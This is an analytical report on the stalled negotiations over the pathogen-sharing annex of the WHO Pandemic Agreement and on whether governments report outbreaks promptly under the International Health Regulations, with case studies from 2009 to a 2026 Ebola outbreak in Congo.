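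The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is less convincing. Unlike that treaty, the Pandemic Agreement gives the affected industry no commercial reason to want stricter rules and does not penalise countries that stay out. Its ordinary amendments would bind only the parties that accept them.

In the resolution adopting the treaty, WHO's members urged all states to respond in line with its relevant provisions "on a voluntary basis" if a pandemic arrives before the treaty is in force.

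## Why the Pandemic Agreement is not yet open for signature

The dispute holding up the Pandemic Agreement goes back to bird flu. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had lost more people to H5N1 than any other country, announced that it had stopped sending samples to WHO's network of influenza laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, although WHO had told countries in its guidance that the laboratories would not pass samples on without permission. Supari expected that Indonesia would be unable to afford the vaccine, or that richer countries would buy it all first.

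Indonesia had a reasonable legal case for withholding its H5N1 samples. The IHR require states to report outbreaks but do not expressly require them to share virus samples. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, states have sovereign rights over their biological resources, and Indonesia argued that these included viruses from its territory. Withholding the samples was also dangerous, because scientists needed fresh ones to see whether H5N1 was adapting to people.

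The World Health Assembly called for talks that May and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. By then, the H1N1 pandemic had largely confirmed Supari's fears about who gets vaccine first. Under the framework, countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's laboratories. A vaccine maker that wants these viruses must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its output in a pandemic or reserving at least 10 per cent at affordable prices. PAHO notes that manufacturers also help pay to run the laboratory network.

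The framework itself does not bind governments. Only the contracts are binding, so no parliament had to ratify anything. But the framework covers only influenza, and it does not clearly cover genetic sequences, which matter far more to vaccine makers now than in 2011. No flu pandemic has yet tested whether companies would keep their promises if their own governments demanded every dose.

The PABS annex would extend this bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries where such a pathogen emerges would quickly share samples and sequences and receive vaccines, tests and medicines in return.

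### What Article 12 already fixes

Governments agreed on the outline of the system in Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement and left the details to the annex. Article 12 puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing" and requires all parts of the system to start operating at the same time.

The most specific promise is that, in a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" would have to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen responsible, as it produces them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. These products would go to countries according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) lists a fixed share of production among the key requests of developing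 countries, so they won something important in 2025.

Suppose participating manufacturers make 100 million doses of a new vaccine each month for ten months, or one billion in all. WHO would get 20 million doses a month, at least 10 million of them free, and 200 million by the end. If each person needs two doses, those 200 million would be enough for 100 million people, a little over 1 per cent of the world's population. The timing may matter more than the total, because with 20 million doses in the first month, WHO could supply health workers in poorer countries while richer buyers were still waiting for most of their orders.

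The number of doses also depends on which companies take part. If the makers of only half those doses had signed contracts, WHO's share would fall to 100 million. A footnote to Article 12 leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. The *IGWG 6 Statement* by the Independent Panel, which reviewed the COVID-19 response, calls the 20 per cent "a floor - not a ceiling". This is hard to reconcile with the Agreement, which sets 20 per cent as a target and only the donated 10 per cent as a minimum.

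Article 12 is much vaguer about everything else. It requires annual payments but does not specify how much or who pays. The annex must also include "options" for licensing manufacturers in developing countries.

### Why the annex has to come first

Under Article 31 of the agreement, states can sign only after the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) describes this as uncommon in international law.

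The arrangement protects the countries that expect to supply pathogens. If governments had opened the main text for signature in 2025 and 60 of them had ratified it, its duties on surveillance and prevention would apply. An annex proposed later would normally have to follow the amendment procedure, and amendments bind only the parties that accept them. A country with a large vaccine industry could then join the treaty and stay out of the annex, while poorer countries that had already accepted the surveillance duties would have much less to bargain with.

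But the same arrangement lets a disagreement over the annex block the rest of the agreement. Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the "mother agreement" was "kept hostage by this annex" (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). That is a fair description, although countries that want stronger benefit-sharing would probably say the arrangement is meant to work this way.

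### Two designs for the system

Two blocs presented competing designs in July 2026. According to Third World Network, which is close to developing countries, South Africa presented a "federated" model for the Africa Group and Spain presented a "hybrid" model, which the EU supports. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) points out that both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. The main differences are clear from *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), which summarises the Africa Group's proposal, and *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), the slides for the hybrid model.

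| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | With the country of origin or a regional centre | In recognised databases, some open and some restricted |
| How researchers use them | They register once and send requests; only results leave the centre | They accept terms of use, and register if the country of origin requires it |
| When a manufacturer signs a contract with WHO | Before it gets access | Before access, later after promising to sign, or never, as the country of origin chooses |
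| Sharing outside the system | No other route | Allowed, on terms that the two sides agree |

The hybrid slides present the three contract options for samples as traffic lights. Under red, a company gets no sample until it has signed a contract to share benefits. Under orange, it gets the sample in return for a commitment to sign. Under green, it gets the sample with no benefit-sharing condition.

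The hybrid model lets each country set its own conditions, but those conditions will often have little effect unless countries set them together. If a virus has spread to twenty countries and one of them chooses green, a company can get its sample there even if the other nineteen choose red.

A different weakness of the federated model is that vaccine designers need a pathogen's genome sequence itself, and once the sequence has left the centre, anyone who has it can copy it. Supporters answer the complaint that the model would be slow by pointing to a European genomic data project that works in a similar way across 22 countries and can answer queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That project handles human genomes, which are private and enormous compared with the roughly 30,000 letters of a coronavirus genome, so it makes sense for it to leave the data in place and send out only results.

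### The open disputes

Negotiators have not settled which pathogens the system would cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators have moved towards using both a list of known pathogens and a set of risk criteria for new ones. Most developed countries want the definition to say "including" these pathogens, which leaves room for others. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", so that they know exactly what they would have to share.

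The wording reflects a disagreement about pathogens that could cause an international emergency but probably not a pandemic. Some developed countries wanted access to those too, without committing to supply products during such an emergency. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that on those terms "we will not be able to take obligations to share" pathogens.

Countries also disagree about when a government should notify WHO of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Many, especially developed ones, want governments to do so within 24 hours of identifying it. Others want to assess the risk first, because a new virus in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone yet. The EU worries that a government could use the absence of an immediate risk as an excuse for saying nothing.

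**Sequence databases.** Companies can now design some vaccines from a sequence alone, so controlling samples is no longer enough. Scientists post sequences on several platforms, including GenBank, which anyone can use without registering, and GISAID, which restricts access. Developing countries generally want users to identify themselves, because collecting anything from an anonymous user is hard. Opponents see registration as a barrier to research. Attaching a permanent identifier to each sample and sequence to help trace its origin and use has wide support, but negotiators disagree about whether identifiers could replace registration. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* argues that imposing one model on all the world's pathogen databases is technically and legally impossible.

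The talks take place in the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG), which is open to all WHO members. By July 2026, its members broadly agreed that companies' duties should come from contracts with WHO, according to a summary of the talks by IGWG (2026). They still disagreed about when a company must sign. More than 80 developing countries, which submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025, want companies to sign before getting access.

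The meaning of "legally binding" is also unclear. WHO staff told negotiators that the phrase might refer to consequences under WHO's own rules rather than enforcement by a national court. A company that broke its contract might then lose access to future samples, but this would be a weak threat in a pandemic because the company would already have the sample it needed.

**Benefits outside a pandemic.** International emergencies are much more common than pandemics, so this dispute may affect more outbreaks than the 20 per cent rule. In the June and July talks, delegates supported a minimum share of production for international emergencies, but few wanted a single fixed percentage because needs and manufacturing capacity vary so much. The EU has accepted limited sharing of products in such emergencies. Between emergencies, the main issue is money. Negotiators have discussed subscription fees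 and a percentage of companies' revenue, and some governments want the revenue payment to be compulsory.

Under the federated model, the treaty's parties would set the rules together, and a country or regional centre could add its own terms. Both models need a way to decide whether the system covers a particular outbreak. The options include leaving the decision to WHO's Director-General or the parties, or using a fixed list or an algorithm. This decision could determine whether companies owe any doses, so it would attract heavy lobbying in the first weeks of an outbreak.

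### The case for contracts before access

About 100 low- and middle-income countries want benefit-sharing to be mandatory, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (2026). They point to COVID-19, when countries in the global South shared samples quickly and were among the last to get vaccines. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Indonesia's delegate as telling the September 2026 session that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

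South Centre's *Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement (IGWG)*, a collection of statements from a research organisation of developing countries, makes the legal argument that the bargain is unequal if governments have a binding duty to share pathogens while companies can choose whether to join. South Centre therefore wants a minimum number of manufacturers to join before countries' own duties begin. This seems a sensible safeguard, since a promise of 20 per cent from manufacturers that make hardly any vaccine would provide very little. But the requirement could also delay the system for years if companies chose not to join.

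The most common objection is that companies can get pathogens and sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied in November that availability somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A company might pay for legal certainty in ordinary times, but in a pandemic, with governments offering billions for a vaccine, it would probably take the sequence from wherever it could find it.

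### The case for easier access

Zampetti calls the demand for contracts before access a "transactional approach" that is unlikely to get good results. The European case is mainly that delays in sharing a sequence slow vaccines for everyone, and that a system companies avoid will produce no doses. According to the hybrid slides, governments should compare the proposal with "today's fragmented reality" and not with an ideal system that might attract nobody.

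Alexandra Finch, who manages a project for a panel that campaigns for a global health convention, thinks a hybrid model best reflects how scientists share data. But her support depends on lasting identifiers and enforceable benefit-sharing obligations, and the critics say those obligations are missing. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network argues that a route with no benefit-sharing conditions violates Article 12.

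Drug companies have made a similar case about speed. Their main international federation has long argued that researchers need immediate access to pathogens without negotiating over each one, and that joining benefit-sharing schemes should be voluntary for companies. In 2022 it offered to reserve part of companies' production in a pandemic for vulnerable people in poorer countries, provided that richer countries gave financial and political support. So companies object less to reserving part of their production than to making access to pathogens depend on it.

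A company also cannot deliver its 20 per cent if its home government blocks exports. Article 12 requires the annex to help products move across borders, but that requirement would not bind a government outside the treaty. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, will not be a party, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. An American company could still sign a contract with WHO, but the treaty would not oblige its government to let the doses leave.

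### Enforcing the bargain at the point of sale

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, proposes a different way to secure doses. The main source of leverage would be governments' control over what companies may sell, instead of access to samples. To register or sell a pandemic vaccine, a manufacturer would have to show that it had an agreement with WHO to share some of it. Nobody would need to prove which sample or sequence the company had used, and scientists could share data freely.

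This deals with the copying problem better than either of the other models. But it works only if governments with large markets take part, since a company can ignore a small country's conditions but could hardly ignore the EU's. Governments would also have to threaten to withhold a vaccine from their own people during a pandemic, and few companies would believe them. Governments could partly avoid this problem by requiring the agreements in advance. Even then, poorer countries would have to rely on regulators in richer ones, so many understandably prefer to keep control of the samples.

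### The missed deadline and the new one

The Assembly set up the working group in May 2025 and asked it to submit the annex a year later. The group first met that July, and in November it discussed a first draft prepared by its officers (WHO, *Report of the meeting*, 2025). Governments did not reach agreement at the March 2026 session and suspended it until late April. Ramakrishnan (2026) blames the developed countries in *IGWG6 suspended, EU and other developed countries refused to accept equitable PABS*, though European negotiators would presumably give a different account. Governments then negotiated for another week, and on 1 May WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. On 22 May the Assembly gave them another year.

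Governments could have finished sooner by calling a special session of the Assembly in 2026. At the end of the July round, Tedros said that many of them thought they could complete the annex that year (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*). But the September round reached no consensus, despite some progress on defining pathogens. The ninth round ended on 13 November without agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both access and benefits. Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March 2027 (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*) and hope to have the annex ready for the Assembly that May.

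WHO is also due to choose its next head in May 2027. Patnaik (2026) writes in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO* that the campaign will inevitably affect the talks.

The length of the talks has become a problem in itself. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who became co-chair in November, had warned in an interview that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). An Australian vice-chair who left in July told colleagues that her baby had been six months old when the talks began and was now five and a half. Long talks are especially hard on small delegations. Some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the earlier treaty negotiations, while an African country might have sent one or two.

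### Trading information for products

Any treaty in which some states hold the information and others hold the products is likely to run into similar trouble, because the two sides deliver at different times. A country can share a pathogen's sequence within days, but the vaccine arrives months later, when the country has nothing left to withhold. It therefore has good reason to demand a firm promise of vaccine access before sharing. But arguing about that promise during an outbreak delays the vaccine for everyone, including that country.

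Information also loses its bargaining value once other countries have their own samples. Indonesia had a strong position in 2007 because H5N1 was not spreading easily between people and scientists had few other sources for the strains circulating there. With a fast-moving virus, the first country to find it might have only a few days before another country had a sample too. Withholding therefore gives a country the least leverage in the outbreaks most likely to become pandemics.

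Another difficulty is that the products mostly belong to companies, which are not parties to the treaty. A government that finds a virus can usually release the sequence itself, but a government that promises vaccines must buy them or make a company supply them.

The duty to notify WHO of outbreaks avoids most of this. Every state gives warnings and benefits from other states' warnings, so nobody has to decide what a warning is worth. That is probably one reason governments agreed on notification in 2005 but are still arguing over the exchange Indonesia demanded in 2007.

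The case only partly supports the Chatham House idea that negotiators can leave the hardest questions until later. Postponing the annex allowed governments to adopt a treaty in 2025, when they might well have adopted nothing otherwise. But the question was still hard after an extra year, and the delay now holds up parts of the treaty that have little to do with pathogen-sharing. Postponement would have done less harm if the rest of the agreement could have taken effect without the annex, although poorer countries might then have refused to adopt it.

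If governments also miss the May 2027 target, they could use the same approach as in 2011. The Assembly could adopt a non-binding framework, and WHO could sign contracts with willing manufacturers. That would not oblige any country to share a pathogen, but it could secure some vaccine without waiting for 60 ratifications.

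## Whether governments report outbreaks when the law requires it

Governments agreed on the duty to notify WHO of outbreaks far more easily than they have agreed on sharing pathogens and vaccines. Complying with this duty is harder, because any harm from reporting falls on the country that has the outbreak. Nobody publishes a record of how quickly each country notifies WHO, so the evidence comes from studies of reporting delays and a few well-documented outbreaks.

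### What a government weighs

A government that reports an outbreak can expect laboratory help, some money and some praise abroad, but also cancelled flights and trade embargoes. The IHR set no formal penalty for failing to report, but a government can avoid those disruptions by staying silent only if nobody else reveals the outbreak.

A rough model shows how these fit together. Let *T* be the trade and travel losses once the world knows, *H* the value of outside help, and *D* the extra damage the disease does at home if the government stays silent. Let *q* be the probability that someone else exposes the outbreak, and *R* the damage to the government's reputation if that happens. Reporting costs *T* − *H*, while silence costs *D* + *q* × (*T* + *R*). A government that cares only about its own country therefore does better by reporting when

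(1 − *q*) × *T* < *H* + *D* + *q* × *R*

Suppose *T* is 100, *H* and *D* are 10 each, and *R* is 20. Reporting is then better for a government than hiding the outbreak only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If other countries imposed milder restrictions and *T* fell to 50, reporting would be better at any chance above 43 per cent. Whether governments meet their duty to report therefore depends partly on whether other countries meet a second duty in the IHR, which is not to impose excessive restrictions on countries that have outbreaks.

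The model omits two important reasons an outbreak may go unreported. Local officials may hide it from the national government to protect their careers, or the government may not have noticed it.

### Reporting times before and after the 2005 rules

The best long-run figures come from *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016), which extended a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues. For 347 outbreaks from WHO's public bulletins, it estimated when each one began, was discovered and was first made public. The median time from start to discovery was 20 days, and from start to public communication 32 days.

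They then compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised IHR came into force. On any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was about 84 per cent more likely to be discovered under the new rules. Public communication improved by only 18 per cent, which was not statistically significant, as the plausible range ran from a slight slowdown to an improvement of about half.

The law may have contributed little even to the faster discovery of outbreaks. When Kluberg and colleagues compared the periods before and after June of other years, the largest improvement appeared in 2005, two years before the rules took effect. States had adopted the text that May, so some may have started preparing early, but SARS and the spread of the internet would explain the timing just as well.

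The delay between discovering an outbreak and telling the public matters most for compliance, because someone already knows about the outbreak during that time. The figures below are medians in days.

| Outbreaks | Start to discovery | Start to public communication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| Most democratic quarter of countries | 17 | 23 |
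| Least democratic quarter of countries | 10 | 32.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks sooner than the most democratic ones but took about nine days longer to make them public. This looks like concealment, though Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy pattern across the four groups, and the third group was slower than the fourth both to discover outbreaks and to make them public. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links a freer press and wider internet use to shorter reporting delays, which also suggests concealment.

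These studies can't measure compliance directly, because a government can notify WHO in confidence without telling the public, and the first public report often comes from a journalist or a doctor. The data also exclude any outbreak that a government successfully hid.

WHO has long said that more than 60 per cent of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. A local newspaper can easily be quicker than a health ministry, so governments were not necessarily hiding these outbreaks. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* compared who first made 398 outbreaks public between 1996 and 2009, and found that governments became faster over the period.

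Much of the delay in responding to outbreaks has causes other than secrecy. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* found delays of about two weeks between the first patient's symptoms and a response in 29 of 67 outbreaks. The apparent reasons included remote locations, armed conflict, weak local responses and waiting for a laboratory result. In at least one outbreak, in the Central African Republic, waiting for a government declaration also contributed.

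Hoffman and Silverberg (2018) compared delays in the H1N1, Ebola and Zika outbreaks and concluded that slow international mobilisation caused more of the delay than poor surveillance. Brazil, for example, confirmed Zika in May 2015, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until February 2016, after doctors had reported a rise in birth defects. Responses seemed to come sooner when the disease was new and when Americans were infected, but not when the outbreak was more severe. Three cases are too few to test these patterns, but they suggest that the international response can be slow even when a government reports an outbreak promptly.

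### Mexico in 2009

In early April 2009, online monitoring systems picked up reports of a respiratory outbreak in La Gloria, a village in Veracruz, Mexico. WHO's regional office asked Mexico to verify the reports on 11 April, and Mexico confirmed the outbreak the next day. On 17 April, Mexico put its hospitals on alert for unusually severe pneumonia. The United States notified WHO on 18 April of a new influenza virus in two children in California, and on 23 April a Canadian laboratory found the same virus in Mexican samples.

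Here the system worked more or less as its designers had hoped. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a retrospective analysis, estimates that faster testing of the Californian samples might have brought the global alert forward by about a week. By then, Easter travellers had already carried the virus around both countries, so even a perfect alert would probably not have contained it.

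Argentina, Cuba, Ecuador and Peru suspended flights to Mexico, and China quarantined dozens of Mexican travellers, many of whom had no symptoms. Around 20 countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States or Canada, although people do not catch influenza by eating pork. Rassy and Smith (2013) estimated that Mexico lost almost a million foreign visitors and $2.8 billion in tourism income over five months.

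Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because Mexico closed its own schools and restaurants, and tourists tend to avoid epidemics whether or not their governments tell them to. The help was much smaller than the loss. The World Bank offered $205 million, mostly as loans. In the model's terms, *T* was more than ten times the visible part of *H*. Mexico still reported the outbreak, perhaps because it had little hope of hiding one that had already reached California.

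### China in December 2019 and January 2020

China had more reason than any other country to learn from SARS. It had built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual diseases directly to Beijing. According to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*, it had also expanded its influenza network from 63 laboratories in 2005 to 441 in 2009.

The Independent Panel's chronology begins in December 2019, when patients arrived at Wuhan hospitals with pneumonia of unknown cause. On 30 December the city's health authority sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases. The notices leaked, and by the next day a Chinese business website had reported on them, an international mailing list for disease reports had circulated the news, and Taiwan's health authorities had written to WHO. On 31 December the Wuhan authority published a bulletin, which WHO's office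 in China found online.

WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. China replied on 3 January that it had 44 cases, although the IHR require a first reply within 24 hours. WHO alerted all governments through its restricted website on 5 January and published a bulletin the same day.

If the IHR notification period began with the Wuhan notices, formal notification was due by about 2 January. China missed that deadline by a day or so, which seems a small breach. But under the IHR the period begins only when national authorities receive the information, so local officials can delay for days or weeks beforehand. The rules do not cover cases where a city withholds information from the national government.

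China's later conduct is harder to defend. A state that has notified WHO must keep supplying detailed information, including laboratory results. Several Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the sequence was not public until 11 January, when a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released it. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The panel concluded that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did, and that most governments then wasted February.

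China still reported COVID-19 much faster than it had reported SARS. *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Maffioli, 2020) dates the first known illness to 8 December 2019 and the first public report to 31 December, a gap of 23 days, compared with 87 days for SARS. Later research has moved the first infections to November or earlier, and investigators still dispute the virus's origin, so 23 days is a minimum. Leaks seem to account for much of the improvement, as WHO learned of the outbreak through a website and a mailing list before China notified it.

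### South Africa in 2021

South African scientists noticed an unusual coronavirus variant in November 2021. The earliest known sample dated from 9 November. The government told WHO about the variant on 24 November and held a press conference the next day. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours on the evening of the press conference. By 28 November, WHO counted 56 countries with travel measures aimed at the variant. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". Researchers warned that cancelled flights could leave them short of laboratory chemicals.

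The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch scientists later found it in a sample taken on 19 November, before South Africa announced the variant. Britain took all 11 African countries off its restricted list on 15 December because the variant was already spreading at home.

Even after such treatment, the same network of scientists in South Africa announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5, the following April. The country has a free press and independent universities, so its government could hardly have suppressed the findings. People in global health often say that such treatment will teach governments to keep quiet, which is a reasonable fear. This deterrent effect would be strongest in countries where officials control the laboratories, and outsiders are least likely to observe it there.

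### How many states exceeded WHO's advice

During the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government and news websites and wrote to embassies to find out what each state had done. Of the 187 states with usable data, 58 (31 per cent) went well beyond the advice. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions.

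Governments abandoned even this degree of restraint during COVID-19. On 30 January 2020, WHO recommended against travel and trade restrictions. By 20 April, every destination in the world had restrictions of some kind, according to the UN's tourism agency.

The IHR allow restrictions stricter than WHO advises if they have scientific grounds, so a count of restrictions that exceed the advice is only an upper limit on the number of breaches.

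Whether the restrictions were justified depends a lot on the disease. *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, a modelling study, found that the 2014 restrictions lowered the risk of importing Ebola. But that risk was already small for most countries, and the restrictions hampered the response. *Ebola: is the response justified?* reports that incoming flights to Liberia fell from 27 a week to 6, and that medical supplies and experts had trouble getting in. Restrictions that prolong an epidemic at its source could easily raise the risk for everyone later.

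The case for border measures is stronger for a respiratory virus. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that restrictions on travel from China cut exported COVID-19 cases by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February, though this only delayed the spread unless countries also reduced transmission at home. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, eliminated the virus for long periods, and used the time to vaccinate most of its population before COVID-19 spread widely there. WHO's blanket advice against travel restrictions in January 2020 now looks too confident.

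Restrictions work best when governments impose them early, before the virus has spread, which is also when they most clearly penalize the country that reported the outbreak. Compensating that country would ease the conflict better than a rule that governments will ignore, but the IHR do not provide any compensation.

### Capacity scores and COVID-19

Besides the IHR self-assessments and outside evaluations, researchers have built a Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both later had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls among rich countries.

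The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) tested the scores across 177 countries. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful association between any of the main preparedness measures and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) instead used excess deaths, which do not depend on how well a country counts its COVID-19 cases, and found that countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality after adjusting for age.

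The second method handles undercounting better, so the scores probably measure something real. But they measure whether a country has laboratories and plans, not whether its leaders will use them. A country with a high score could still handle reporting as either South Africa or China did.

### Ebola in 2026, the first large test of the amended rules

The amended IHR had been in force for eight months when the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026. The virus was Bundibugyo, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment. By 2 December it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases, 6,209 of them fatal, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

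The outbreak was detected very late. Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing later indicated the outbreak had begun about three months before it was declared. A programme that monitors outbreak reports had found four clusters of similar illness in the wider region in March and April, though it is unclear whether this virus caused them. Think Global Health (2026) compared the outbreak with five earlier ones and found that none had been nearly as large when announced. This one had 246 suspected cases, five times as many as the West African epidemic had when it was announced.

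The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested its first samples on 30 April, and they came back negative. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads Congo's national laboratory, told Michigan Public (2026) that the standard testing machine could not detect this species. According to his account in MyJoyOnline, the Bunia laboratory then set the samples aside instead of sending them on for further tests.

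WHO heard of the outbreak on 5 May, after its country office noticed social media posts about a cluster of deaths in the mining area of Mongbwalu. Four health workers there had died within four days. The national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus in further samples on 15 May. The same day, Congo declared the outbreak and Uganda confirmed an imported case.

Neither government seems to have hidden much once it knew. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the 17 May statement that declared an international emergency, WHO's Director-General, Tedros, thanked both for their "frankness". But the first bulletin from WHO (2026) shows that its staff were still following up with both countries on the official IHR notification. The formal notice the law requires apparently lagged behind the information.

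Tedros declared the emergency 12 days after the first alert, which was fast by past standards. In 2014, WHO took more than four months from the first formal report. He also declared it before convening the expert committee, which Health Policy Watch notes no Director-General had done before. Critics faulted WHO for not telling the public until 15 May, ten days after it learned of a suspected outbreak, but those ten days were a small part of a delay of about three months.

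An outbreak in another part of Congo offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 a woman entered hospital in Kasai Province with the common species of Ebola, which the standard test detects. The government declared the outbreak on 4 September, about two weeks later, and it ended with 64 cases. The same government, under nearly the same law, reported much sooner than in 2026 when its laboratories could detect the disease. The test can't be the whole explanation, because Kasai was also free of the fighting that has made the 2026 outbreak so hard to control.

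#### The restrictions that followed

The day after WHO declared the emergency, the United States began barring most foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan within the previous 21 days, although South Sudan had no cases. On 22 May, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry, and asked states to report any such measures. Six days later, Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa's public health agency, said that 15 countries had travel restrictions (Cullinan, 2026, *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*).

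Scientific American reports that the American order aimed to keep cases out and give officials time to assess the outbreak. CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026) adds that infected people may travel before they have symptoms, so temperature checks at airports would miss them. WHO replied that border closures push people towards unmonitored crossings. Both points are sound, but neither shows how many cases a ban prevents or causes.

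A government that resents travel restrictions on its own country can impose them on another within months. Visiting Kampala in June, Tedros argued that countries should lift their restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting openly (allAfrica, 2026, *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*). Uganda had by then closed its own border with Congo, against WHO's advice (AJMC, 2026). In October, after a traveller who had left Uganda without symptoms tested positive in Nigeria, Uganda barred people who had been in Congo from passing through (allAfrica, 2026, *Uganda Restricts Transit for Travellers From DR Congo*).

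Congo reported the outbreak openly but got little relief from the travel bans. Its health minister, Roger Kamba, called them discriminatory on 5 June, while acknowledging that the country's first response had been inadequate. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Congo was negotiating with Washington for an early end to the US ban. But by mid-July the United States had extended it to all travellers who had recently been in Congo, and American citizens could be stopped from boarding flights home until 21 days after they left Congo (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). The epidemic had grown a great deal by then, so the extension was not simply a punishment for reporting.

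Aid was also unreliable. Kaseya said pledges reached $498.8 million on 25 May but fell to about $290 million three days later, below the roughly $319 million needed. The United States, however, announced $112 million of its own in under two weeks.

The 2024 amendments made little visible difference to any of this. WHO now had to consider whether the outbreak was a pandemic emergency, and decided it was not. As South Centre (2025) points out, the amendments gave WHO no new powers and did nothing to deter countries from imposing restrictions.

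### Which levers improved reporting

The evidence is strongest for outside sources. They prompted the first exchange with Mexico in 2009, told WHO about Wuhan before China did, and alerted WHO to the 2026 outbreak while the local laboratory was still getting negative results. In the model they raise *q*, the chance of exposure, and they work whether the government is secretive or just slow.

When officials don't know about an outbreak, laboratories matter at least as much as a legal duty to report. In Bunia, Congo, a test for a second species of Ebola would have helped far more than a stricter duty. Laboratories help much less when officials already know about an outbreak and don't want to report it, as in the first weeks of January 2020.

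Aid has clearly helped build laboratories. After the H1N1 emergency began, American-backed disease centres worked with 57 countries to set up or improve testing for the virus, 46 of them within about a month, according to *Ten years of global disease detection and counting*. Losing aid may also do harm. The United States used to help move samples from remote areas to central laboratories, and Grace Tran, a former American aid official, told Michigan Public (*U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak*, 2026) that the recent cuts were part of the reason Ebola circulated for so long. The faulty test and the fighting would have caused delay anyway, so it is uncertain how much the cuts added. There is even less evidence that the promise of aid persuades a reluctant government to report.

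Reputation probably has some effect, because no government since SARS has tried to hide a large epidemic for as long as China did in 2003. But concealment became harder over the same period, and it is difficult to separate fear of disgrace from fear of being caught. The effect of the legal duty is also hard to isolate. Outbreak discovery improved around the time states adopted the 2005 rules, but public communication, which governments control most directly, barely improved.

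Better records would resolve much of the uncertainty about whether governments report on time. For each outbreak, WHO could publish the dates on which a local clinic first suspected an outbreak, the national authority learned of it, WHO asked for verification, and the government replied. Some countries already collect some of these dates under a voluntary target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authorities, and seven days to mount a first response. Genetic sequencing could provide an independent estimate of when the outbreak began.

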